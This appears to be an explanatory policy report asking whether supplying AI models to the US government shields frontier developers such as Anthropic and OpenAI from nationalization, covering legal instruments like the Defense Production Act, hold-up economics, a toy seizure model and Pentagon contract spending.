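# Does becoming indispensable to government protect an AI company from being taken over?

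## How could a government take control of an AI developer, and what is dependence supposed to prevent?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Private shareholders own them, and their managers decide what to train and whom to sell it to. In recent years they have also begun supplying models to the state, including defence and intelligence agencies. This raises the question of whether a state that relies on a company will leave it alone or take it over, which governments have faced before with other essential industries. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the question circulated mostly among AI safety specialists and scenario writers until early 2026, when the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration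 calls the Department of War) fell out with Anthropic over the military use of its models.

The argument that dependence protects a company is that a takeover would disrupt a service the government needs. Suppose a government uses one company's models to plan operations, find software flaws and analyze intelligence. Taking over the company would mean lawsuits, new management and very probably the departure of researchers who don't want to become civil servants and can easily find other work. The government would have the current models, but those would be outdated within months, and the people who know how to build the next ones would be gone. Officials who need the service therefore have a selfish reason to bargain with the company, and the more they need it, the stronger the reason. The argument assumes that officials can see what they would lose, but it doesn't depend on gratitude or any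 contract clause.

Dependence protects a firm from a takeover only if the government has no replacement for the firm's service and taking control would interrupt that service. Indispensability here means the degree to which a government would lose an important function if a firm's service stopped and no substitute were ready. It can fall quickly, because a second supplier with clearance for the same classified network is enough to reduce it. The second condition does not always hold, because "taking control" covers several quite different acts, and some of them would not interrupt the service.

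No government has yet seized a frontier developer. The law and the public statements of the people involved indicate what officials can do and have considered, but not how a seizure would turn out.

### Forms of state control

Seizure means that the state takes ownership or operational control of a firm without its consent. A government could take control without ownership by installing its own managers and leaving the shares with their current holders. Most people who talk about nationalizing AI companies mean seizure. The argument that dependence protects a company applies well here, because a takeover would risk losing the staff and disrupting the service that the government needs.

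Under compulsion, the state orders a firm to supply something, or to supply it on set terms, but leaves the firm's ownership and management in place. The purpose of such an order is to keep the service running, so a government's fear of losing the service is a weak reason not to issue one and, if anything, a reason to do so.

Under exclusion, a government stops buying from a firm and may bar government contractors from using the firm's products. In the United States, an agency can issue a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that lets it keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work on security grounds. Dependence should protect a firm well here, because the government loses the firm's service by excluding it. Yet it did not stop the Pentagon from announcing such a designation against Anthropic in February 2026, hours before US forces used the company's tools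 in strikes on Iran (Duffy, *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*).

A government can also act against a particular model while leaving the company and its contracts alone. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to sort users by nationality. Such an order need not disrupt the government's own work, since agencies can keep using a model that foreigners and the general public cannot. Even a firm that the intelligence services cannot replace might therefore lose the right to sell its best product.

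Finally, the state can become a part-owner by holding shares in a firm, with or without a say in how managers run it. Trump told reporters in June 2026 that he was open to a "partnership" of this kind with AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

A developer protected from one of these may still be exposed to another. A government that could not replace a developer might never consider excluding it, but might be more likely to use compulsion against it. Anyone who says that government work keeps a company "safe" therefore has to specify which of these it is safe from.

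### The legal instruments

People who discuss a government takeover of AI most often cite the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how Congress passed it to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, and how presidents have since extended its use to goods as varied as missiles and baby formula. Congress let four of the act's seven original titles expire in 1953. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, points out that one of them was Title II, which contained the power to requisition property. The act therefore no longer gives the government a power to take over an AI company.

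Other requisition powers exist, including one in the Selective Service Act of 1948 that still lets the president take possession of a plant whose operator refuses a military order. That power covers plants, mines and other facilities that produce articles or materials, and it is far from obvious that a company whose product is a trained model fits that description.

Two procurement statutes govern exclusion. Duffy compares them, and Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) explain the older one's requirements to their law firm's clients in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

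| Instrument | What it permits | What it requires | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders (Title I) | Making a firm accept a government order and fill it ahead of others | A presidential judgement that the order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence | Any firm, whether or not it already sells to the government |
| DPA allocation (Title I) | Directing where materials, services and facilities go | For control of the civilian market, a finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious dislocation | Any firm that holds or uses the resource |
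| Wartime requisition | Taking property or plants | The DPA power lapsed in 1953; the Selective Service Act power requires refusal of a military order | Operators of plants and other production facilities |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Pentagon exclusion of a source from contracts for certain national security systems, without notice to the target | A finding that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a covered system, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | Suppliers and subcontractors, for products bound for the Pentagon |
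| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (including 41 U.S.C. 4713) | Exclusion of a source from federal contracts | A supply-chain-risk finding; Duffy lists work through an interagency council, 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and review by the D.C. Circuit | Suppliers and subcontractors |
| Export controls | Barring foreign nationals from a technology, abroad or inside the country | National-security grounds, which the government did not publish when it used the power in June 2026 | Any firm with technology that the controls cover |
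| New legislation | Whatever Congress enacts within the Constitution, from licences to public ownership | Passage by both houses and a signature or an override; compensation for property taken | Any firm |

Only the two procurement statutes depend on a firm being in the government's supply chain. A developer that turned down every federal contract would still be subject to the DPA, export controls and legislation by Congress. Taking government work removes none of these exposures and adds the risk of losing that work.

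As the government's dependence on an AI developer grows, the finding required by the DPA becomes easier to make and the one required by section 3252 becomes harder. To use the DPA, a president has to connect an order to the national defence, and that gets easier with every classified system that runs on the firm's models. A government lawyer could make much of the case from the company's own announcements. Section 3252 requires a finding that an adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, which is awkward to assert about a product that the military uses every day and plans to keep using for months. Congress wrote the provision with foreign adversaries in mind. Mortlock and colleagues believe that the government had earlier used it against Kaspersky of Russia and Huawei of China, while Duffy finds no earlier public designation of any company.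 On either account, an American developer was a new kind of target.

The scope of the DPA's scarcity test is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents a finding that a material is scarce and critical as a condition for any use of Title I. Section 101(b) of the DPA requires that finding only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. On the narrower reading, which follows the statute's wording more closely, a president would not need a finding of scarcity to make a developer fill the Pentagon's orders first.

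Export controls require the least public justification from the government. Loveless, an export attorney, writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, so a model is a natural subject for them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nonetheless treats the June order as an escalation in its client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials had not disclosed the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the public could not check the government's reasoning.

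The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950 and has let the act lapse at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for the stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed that law in early September. The priorities power is not among the few sections exempt from expiry. A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the act until September 2031 and limit Title I to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion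 by August. Presidents readily declare national emergencies, so the new condition would probably slow a determined White House more than stop it.

### Can the DPA change a model or its terms of service?

The sharpest legal dispute is over what a priority order can demand. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which wanted to keep two limits on how the military used its Claude models. Mortlock and colleagues write that the act would "theoretically" have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's own terms. They do not develop the point, and "theoretically" is an important qualification.

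There is a case for the broad reading. Title I covers services as well as goods, and it requires firms to accept contracts as well as to change the order in which they fill them. The argument is that a government that can require a company to sell to it must have some power over the terms, because otherwise the company could defeat any order by attaching conditions no buyer would accept. Removing usage restrictions also changes the contract without changing the model.

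However, a priority order moves a buyer to the front of the queue for something the firm already sells. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations under the act allow a firm to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the firm's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the firm does not supply. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that "terms of sale" means price, delivery and payment, not rules on what soldiers may do with a product.

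The public argument tended to conflate two demands. Dropping a restriction from a contract changes no software, but retraining a model to stop refusing certain requests means building a new version, and ordering a product that does not yet exist is much further from what Title I was made for. The government's position looks arguable on the first demand and weak on the second. No court has had to decide, because the Pentagon turned to excluding the company instead. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that Trump maintains existing laws already give the government the power to rein in AI, but experts warn that nobody has tested these Cold War tools against frontier models.

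The DPA's allocation power offers a less obvious route to control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, studies a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work, into one project under its direct control. She suggests that the president might use the DPA to steer computing resources to such a project until nobody else could train a frontier model. AI companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete at the frontier. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. If it is, being indispensable would do little to protect a company, because the government could keep using its existing models while denying it the chips to train new ones.

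### Soft nationalization

Many people who study the subject expect state control to grow through a series of fairly modest steps rather than an abrupt seizure, with full ownership as a last resort. This view is called "soft nationalization". A government wants assured access to a frontier developer's model, protection of the model from theft, and some say over its release. It can get each of these by rule, contract or informal pressure. Outright ownership would add little, and the government would have to pay enormous compensation and risk wrecking the research that made the firm valuable.

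A Cairo Review essay describes the steps by which the US government might take control of an AI developer. The first is visibility, through reporting duties, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to share safety-test results, and a June 2026 order set up a voluntary 30-day window in which agencies can examine a model before release. The second step is conditional permission, with official approval required for some training runs or releases. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development work, procurement dependence and government priority in the use of hardware. According to the essay, a takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed to satisfy the government or a crisis intervened. The essay attributes this delay to developers' entanglement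 in cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer platforms, and to questions of liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that a direct takeover would raise and nobody could settle quickly.

The third step matters most for the question of dependence. A company that hoped to become too useful to seize would pursue classified work and deep procurement ties, but the essay places these at the last stage before seizure. The same contract can protect a company or bring it closer to a takeover, and reading the contract won't show which. The essay also counts military dependence among four developments that could push Washington to that stage or past it, because a state that relies on a model in cyber operations or targeting will want guaranteed access and the right to override the supplier. This is one writer's forecast, with no completed takeover to support it, but it is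 a plausible account of how a government's dependence on a company could lead it to take control.

If reporting rules count as a first step towards nationalization, almost any regulation confirms the soft-nationalization argument, and banks and airlines have been half-nationalized for decades. Governments also reverse these steps. The reporting duties in Biden's order were gone by the end of January 2025, after Trump revoked it, and the June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 was temporary. But the argument does show that a government can gain a great deal of control without going far enough for the threat of disruption to make it hesitate.

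Some proposals would replace this improvisation with triggers. A trigger is a condition set in advance that starts or permits state control, such as a model reaching a given capability. The Cairo Review's four developments are not triggers, since no law specifies what must happen when one occurs. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn comes closer because it mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, though the Cairo Review essay treats this as a sign of contingency planning, not immediate policy. Congress had passed no new AI law of this kind by the start of December 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters gave the party a mandate on AI, though it is still unclear what legislation will result.

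### What executives have said, and why firms seek government work

The heads of AI companies have discussed nationalization openly. Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* collects several of their remarks from around the time of the Anthropic dispute. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, told an industry gathering that if Silicon Valley threatened everyone's white-collar jobs and also spurned the military, the government would nationalize its technology. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called this a good point.

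Of these, Karp's remark comes closest to the claim that dependence protects a company. Reversed, it implies that firms which serve the military can expect to stay independent. But he was warning other companies about the consequences of refusing, and he did not explain why Palantir itself seeks defence contracts. His reasoning is also more about political goodwill than about disruption, and goodwill might lead a government to spare a loyal supplier even if it could easily replace it.

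By the end of November 2026 several executives were asking for more state power over their products. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases. It also describes a memo in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", a set of fixed costs that large firms can absorb and small ones cannot. Both proposals would regulate models but leave the companies with their owners, and a cynic might see them as a way to head off something worse.

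Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for outright public ownership, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objecting to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Becoming more useful to the Pentagon would not answer that objection and might well strengthen it.

None of the executives quoted here says they courted the government to avoid a takeover. The suggestion that a deal might serve that purpose comes from the journalist Casey Newton. On a podcast that Wilkins cites, he guessed at Altman's thinking, saying that an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon could "release the pressure on the industry overall" if other companies signed on to it. OpenAI also has the usual reasons to want defence contracts, which bring in money and give a firm a voice when officials write the rules, and some executives plainly believe in the cause. When Amodei turned down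 the Pentagon's final offer in February, he said that the company's "strong preference" was to keep serving the department, and he promised to help with a smooth transition to another provider if the department chose to leave. That help would make removing the company less disruptive, so he was probably not counting on the disruption for protection.

A company's motive for taking government contracts doesn't determine whether they protect it from a takeover. The contracts might make a company very hard to seize even if it only wanted the revenue, and a company that took them for protection might only make itself worth seizing.

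## Why might dependence deter a takeover, and why might it invite one?

The more damage a takeover would do, the better dependence protects an AI developer. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* traces that damage step by step in a thought experiment. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, wrote the essay after the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026. Because its details are invented, the scenario can show how a takeover might go wrong but not how likely that is.

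### What a takeover would damage

A government that forced a developer to hand over its current model would have one of the best systems available for only about three months. Within a year, jhallard estimates, the model might lag behind rivals' models and even behind what capable hobbyists can run on their own machines. To stay current, the government would need the company's next model, so it would have to control the research as well as the product.

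Researchers can frustrate that kind of control without refusing an order. They stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to cover themselves. In the scenario, the company retrains its model as the government ordered, but the job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended and who object most to the order. Many people at this level are already rich, and California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move straight to a competitor. They take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which training choices tend to work and how to interpret a strange result. Their managers have to reorganize the teams they leave, which slows projects unrelated to the government.

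The company's finances suffer next. According to jhallard, frontier developers were trading at around 25 times their revenue and had promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Investors who think the state might take a company's technology will pay less for its shares, and the company then struggles to raise the money for those commitments. The government steps in with loan guarantees and demands board seats in return. It also brings classified work, whose clearance rules divide the staff. Customers leave, the company loses the usage data that helped train new models, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

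In this account, the decline starts when investors begin to lose confidence, well before the government seizes any chips. The argument therefore also counts against compulsion, at least where an order extends to research.

How much the government would mind using an older model depends on what it uses the model for. An office that summarizes reports could use last year's model with little loss. jhallard accepts that the military often prefers reliable systems to the newest ones, but thinks that in cyberwarfare and scenario planning a small advantage in intelligence quickly becomes a large one. A company is therefore better protected if the government depends on its ongoing research than if it depends on a model the company has already delivered.

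### The hold-up problem

Economists who study buyers and suppliers have long argued that dependence can lead one to take over the other. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain why using a printing press that its owner leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying it off costs $4,000, so the owner breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can threaten to leave unless the price falls to just over $3,500, and the owner's best choice is to accept. The $2,000 difference is an "appropriable quasi rent", meaning the part of an asset's earnings that depends on keeping its present partner.

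This is the hold-up problem, in which one side invests in a relationship and the other can then exploit the first side's lack of alternatives to rewrite the deal. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, traces the potential for hold-up to firm-specific investments.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper that can't find another press tonight will pay more than the agreed price, and the owner can always claim that the machine has broken down. Even an illegal threat to remove the press works, because the newspaper would lose money long before a judge ruled. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally don't.

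A military using AI in an operation is in much the same position as the newspaper. Fortune (2026) reports that after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic described the question as routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagined an outage or a refusal during the next fight and went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Michael described a "whoa moment" in which the department's leaders realized how far they might depend on one software provider with no alternative. Anthropic's question was enough to make secure supply a priority for the department.

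Klein and colleagues expect ownership to become more likely as each side's assets become more specialized to the other, because the cost of writing and enforcing contracts rises faster than the cost of ownership. Oliver Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) describes a similar process, which he called the "fundamental transformation". A buyer may start with many bidders, but once it and the winner have invested in working together, each would find the other hard to replace. Williamson counted skills learned on the job among these investments. An AI developer and a defence department make many such investments, including security clearances and software built around one model.

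The best-known example is the car body maker Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. The exclusive contract reassured Fisher about investing in specialized machines. Demand then shifted towards closed cars, which made up more than 65 per cent of General Motors' output by 1924. General Motors came to think the price too high, and Fisher refused to build plants beside its assembly lines. The two companies merged in 1926. The Fisher brothers had apparently kept complete control until then, although General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, which shows that even a majority stake need not give an owner control of a firm. Ronald Coase, whose work on why firms exist inspired this literature, later disputed that Fisher had exploited General Motors' dependence at all, so the case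 illustrates the argument better than it proves it.

The theory doesn't imply that a worried government will seize its supplier. General Motors bought its supplier's shares by agreement, and a state that takes over a company without consent faces resentment that an ordinary buyer doesn't. A government also has less drastic remedies. Klein and colleagues note that a publisher afraid of a hold-up may pay for standby presses, and the Pentagon did something similar by making agreements with other AI companies. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that those agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

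The prospect of future business can also restrain both sides. A government that will need a developer's next three models has a reason to treat the company decently now. Klein and colleagues point out that this restraint fails if the parties know which deal will be their last, since neither then has future business to lose by cheating. A government might think it had reached its last deal with an AI developer if it believed the current model could build its own successors without the company's researchers.

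### How working for the state exposes a company

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of American multinationals, Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how a company's bargaining position can weaken after it invests in a country. A government that wants a mine offers a foreign company generous terms, because nobody knows whether there is enough ore and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is producing, the company can't take it away, the risk has passed and local officials have learned more about the business. The original terms then look far too generous, and the government demands new ones. Klein and colleagues, in a footnote, call the relevance of hold-ups to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

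An AI developer cannot move its data centres any more than a mining company can move its mine, and a government could occupy them. But a mine keeps yielding ore under new managers, whereas a model loses much of its value unless somebody builds the next one. A developer that keeps producing better models therefore renews its bargaining power every few months. That power weakens if the government learns to adapt and run the models itself, which government contracts can help it do.

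Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a guide that the Pentagon published in August 2025 to help its contracting officers obtain intellectual property rights in military AI systems. The Pentagon wants to be able to modify and upgrade those systems with or without the contractor's participation. Such rights would reduce the disruption if the government took over the supplier. They would also make a takeover less useful, since the government could already do much of what it wanted.

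Possessing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it, would go further. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies, financial survival or staff security clearances. He proposes that governments gain this independence by using models whose weights are public, which would require no takeover. His argument relies on the exaggerated claim that open models have caught up with the best closed ones, but the dependencies he lists still give a state reasons to want control even of a supplier that never refuses a request.

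Thomas Wright, a Brookings Institution fellow and former National Security Council official, thinks that Pentagon pressure could make technology companies more wary of working with the government at all. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), he warned that if a company makes a wrong step, officials could partly nationalize it, or designate it a supply-chain risk and burn it "to the ground". The designation is a danger only to companies that do government work. Partial nationalization could also happen to a company that does none, but it is more likely for one embedded in military systems.

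The threat of designation is powerful because it affects a company's other customers. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* compares Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract with the $18 billion in revenue the company then expected for 2026. Anthropic could easily have given up the contract. The greater danger was that many other companies would have to choose between using its models and working for the government. The article adds that some of those companies might drop the Pentagon instead, and the department would then lose access to their technology. It also suggests that the Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act to rewrite an existing contract. A company without a contract would not face that particular risk.

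A developer that avoided government work would still interest the state. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and say they have seen no credible account of how today's light regulation could last. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so they are not neutral forecasters. Still, AI's importance gives the state a motive to get involved that no single company can remove by turning down contracts.

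### A simple model

A small model shows when the damage from a takeover outweighs the attraction of control. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let v be the yearly value of the service to the government, and g the gain from control as a share of v. Let d be the share of a year's service that the government would lose in the takeover, and L the legal and political cost, in the same units as v. Seizure benefits the government when

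(g − d)v − L > 0.

| Case | v | g | d | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative supplier whose staff would leave | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | −7 |
| The same supplier, with dependence doubled | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | −11 |
| Restrictive supplier whose staff would stay | 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | +2 |
| The same supplier, with dependence doubled | 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | +7 |

Greater dependence makes the cooperative supplier safer and the restrictive one more exposed, because v multiplies the difference between g and d. Dependence deters seizure only when d exceeds g, and invites it when g is larger.

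A company on the wrong side of that line may not notice for some time. With g at 0.6 and d at 0.1, the legal and political drawbacks of seizure outweigh the benefit until v passes 6. The restrictive supplier could therefore sell to the government for years without trouble, then become a target just by selling more.

We can think of g as the share of the service's value that the government expects to lose each year by leaving the company independent. If officials thought there was a one-in-five chance of the company cutting them off for a whole year, g would be about 0.2. A figure of 0.6 implies a much worse relationship, perhaps one in which the supplier forbids the uses that the government values most. Michael made this kind of complaint about Anthropic. SecurityWeek reported that he told a podcast he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomous weapons, and somebody "who's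 not going to wig out in the middle". A supplier raises g each time it refuses the government something or hints that it might.

However, g should include only the benefit that seizure adds beyond milder measures. Suppose an order under the Defense Production Act, or a good second supplier, would secure most of the benefit, so that seizure adds only 0.1. The restrictive supplier's result then falls from +2 to −3. The supplier escapes seizure because the government can get most of what it wants by other means, but the company gains little if those means include an order it was determined to resist.

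The legal and political consequences of a takeover are difficult to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* guesses that the Pentagon was reluctant to use the Defense Production Act because doing so would look authoritarian and bring bad publicity. Installing government managers would presumably look worse. The government would also owe compensation, and investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan. Because the government would own the business in return, it would lose only the value that disappeared with the staff and customers. A takeover that drove them away would therefore raise both d and L.

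Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argues that carrying out the threat to blacklist Anthropic would signal to many other companies what the government will do to force changes in their products. Seizing an AI company would warn other developers even more clearly. Some officials might welcome that warning because it could make other suppliers more obedient, while others would worry that those suppliers would leave the defence market.

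The model also covers only one year, and a patient government would look further ahead. Whether seizing the cooperative supplier would then be worthwhile depends heavily on whether the company could recover. If control brought the same gain every year but the disruption happened only once, the gains would exceed the losses after five years, when yearly gains of 2 would total 10, against 6 for the disruption and 3 for L. If the company instead kept falling behind, so that each year's service was worth a quarter less than it would otherwise have been, the yearly loss would exceed the yearly gain and seizure would never be worthwhile.

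### Would a seized developer lose its value?

Someone who buys a company doesn't acquire what its employees know. Klein and colleagues observe that an owner can dismiss a worker who neglects a machine, but that owning the machine doesn't solve the problem if only that worker knows how to maintain it. The argument that a seized AI developer would lose its value extends this reasoning to a whole research staff. That argument is stronger the more the company's ability lies in unwritten, or tacit, knowledge rather than in things a government can take, such as code, data and chips.

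jhallard supports the argument by pointing to Meta, which hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the top American developers when the essay appeared. This suggests that teams have knowledge that their members don't take with them when they leave individually. But Meta was assembling a new team, whereas a government would be taking over one that already worked.

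Another example in the same essay suggests the opposite. Senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, and OpenAI remained at the frontier. A developer can evidently survive losing some very important people, at least if it can still raise money and hire replacements, which a seized company might find harder. The departures also gave the United States a second leading developer. If researchers left a seized company for an American rival, the government would lose time and money but could still buy the technology from the rival. The damage would be far greater if the seizure frightened researchers and investors across the industry.

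Compelling the company by order avoids part of the problem. An order that only removes a restriction from a contract requires no new work from the researchers, so it can take effect even if some of them resign in protest. But an order to retrain the model would need the cooperation of people who object. Orders therefore work better for getting the current model than for getting future ones.

A government could also take control and leave the managers, pay and research plans alone. This would lower d, though probably not to zero, because employees who expected their shares to rise in value would want compensation. It would also tend to lower g. The government gains little if staff stay because the company still decides which military work to accept, and overruling them on that issue, which caused the dispute, gives them a reason to leave. The restrictive supplier in the table combines a large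 gain from control with almost no disruption, which may be hard to achieve with people who joined the company because of its principles.

A takeover would be easier if the company needed fewer people, an objection that jhallard's essay raises to its own main argument. Developers are trying to automate their research. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers would stop working under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated work would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. Nobody knows whether automation will reach the researchers whose judgement matters most. If it does, a government could simply wait, and jhallard considers this perhaps the most likely outcome over a longer period. In the model, v would rise as d fell. With v at 20 and g still at 0.2, cutting d from 0.6 to zero changes the result from −11 to +1,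 even though the supplier has cooperated throughout.

Deterrence also requires officials to know what they would lose. An official who believes d is 0.1 when it is 0.6 will not be deterred. Officials can see benchmark scores and compliance records, but jhallard doubts they can judge how fast a company's research is moving or which employees matter. The existing model would keep working after its makers left, so a takeover might look like a success for the first few months.

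### Why exclusion follows a different rule

A government that excludes a supplier loses the service and gains no control to offset the disruption. It therefore only has to weigh the benefit of leaving against the switching cost, meaning the time, money and performance lost in moving to another supplier. The more it depends on the supplier, the higher the switching cost.

A government can reduce that cost by keeping the old supplier until a replacement is working. If the service is worth 10 a year and the government stops using it six months before the replacement is ready, it loses 5. If it waits, it pays little more than the cost of the move itself. The Pentagon left itself this option, as Duffy notes. The order that excluded Anthropic gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The supplier has to keep cooperating during the transition, but it has good reason to if it hopes to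 win the customer back.

Dependence can also increase the benefit of leaving. In *A Piece on the Board*, a commentary on the dispute, Jordamøn (2026) argues that Anthropic's role in classified operations made the state dependent on it in a way the state could not accept on conditional terms. On this view, the Pentagon wanted to leave because it relied on the company so heavily. Jordamøn also cites OpenAI's arrival within hours as evidence of how quickly a government can replace one developer with another. But signing a contract is much quicker than replacing a working system, and in October 2026 Toh and Mullins could still not tell whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Officials who judge how hard it is to switch by how quickly a rival will sign may exclude a company they still need.

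## How much does the US government depend on frontier developers today?

Five measures give a better picture of how much the government depends on AI developers than announcements do, because agencies and suppliers both like a deal to look large. The measures are how much money the government has committed, how many people use the models, what work the models do, whether another authorized supplier could take over that work, and how much of a developer's revenue comes from government. The revenue share shows how much the developer needs the government, and therefore how easily it can refuse a demand.

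No single measure is enough to show how much the government depends on frontier developers. Spending can understate dependence because an agency might pay almost nothing for a tool it can't do without, and user counts can overstate it because an agency might give a tool to a million people who would barely notice its absence.

### Contract ceilings and actual spending

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototype AI tools. That figure is the most the department can spend under each agreement, and it could legally commit, or obligate, less. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the combined $800 million assumed the department would exercise every option in all four agreements,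 which it had not promised to do.

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, or 1 per cent of the agreement's ceiling. The work was expected to finish in July 2026, and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted this short schedule with big Pentagon computing contracts that spread a headline figure over many years. The public record has not supported that contrast. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database page on the agreement, still showed $2.0 million obligated at the end of March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded maximum by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows the same amount obligated to Anthropic, but that record dates from August 2025.

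These records may well be incomplete. The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", contracts that fall outside the normal procurement rules. The newsletter writer Jack Poulson says these agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website, and links this to the lack of public reporting on a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing the government. Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but officials blacked out the descriptions. Spending has therefore probably risen above $2 million per company, but the public can't tell by how much.

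Across federal AI spending as a whole, agencies have committed much less money than the headline contract values suggest. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or about 8 per cent. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent of the potential value. Large established contractors dominate these totals, so they are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

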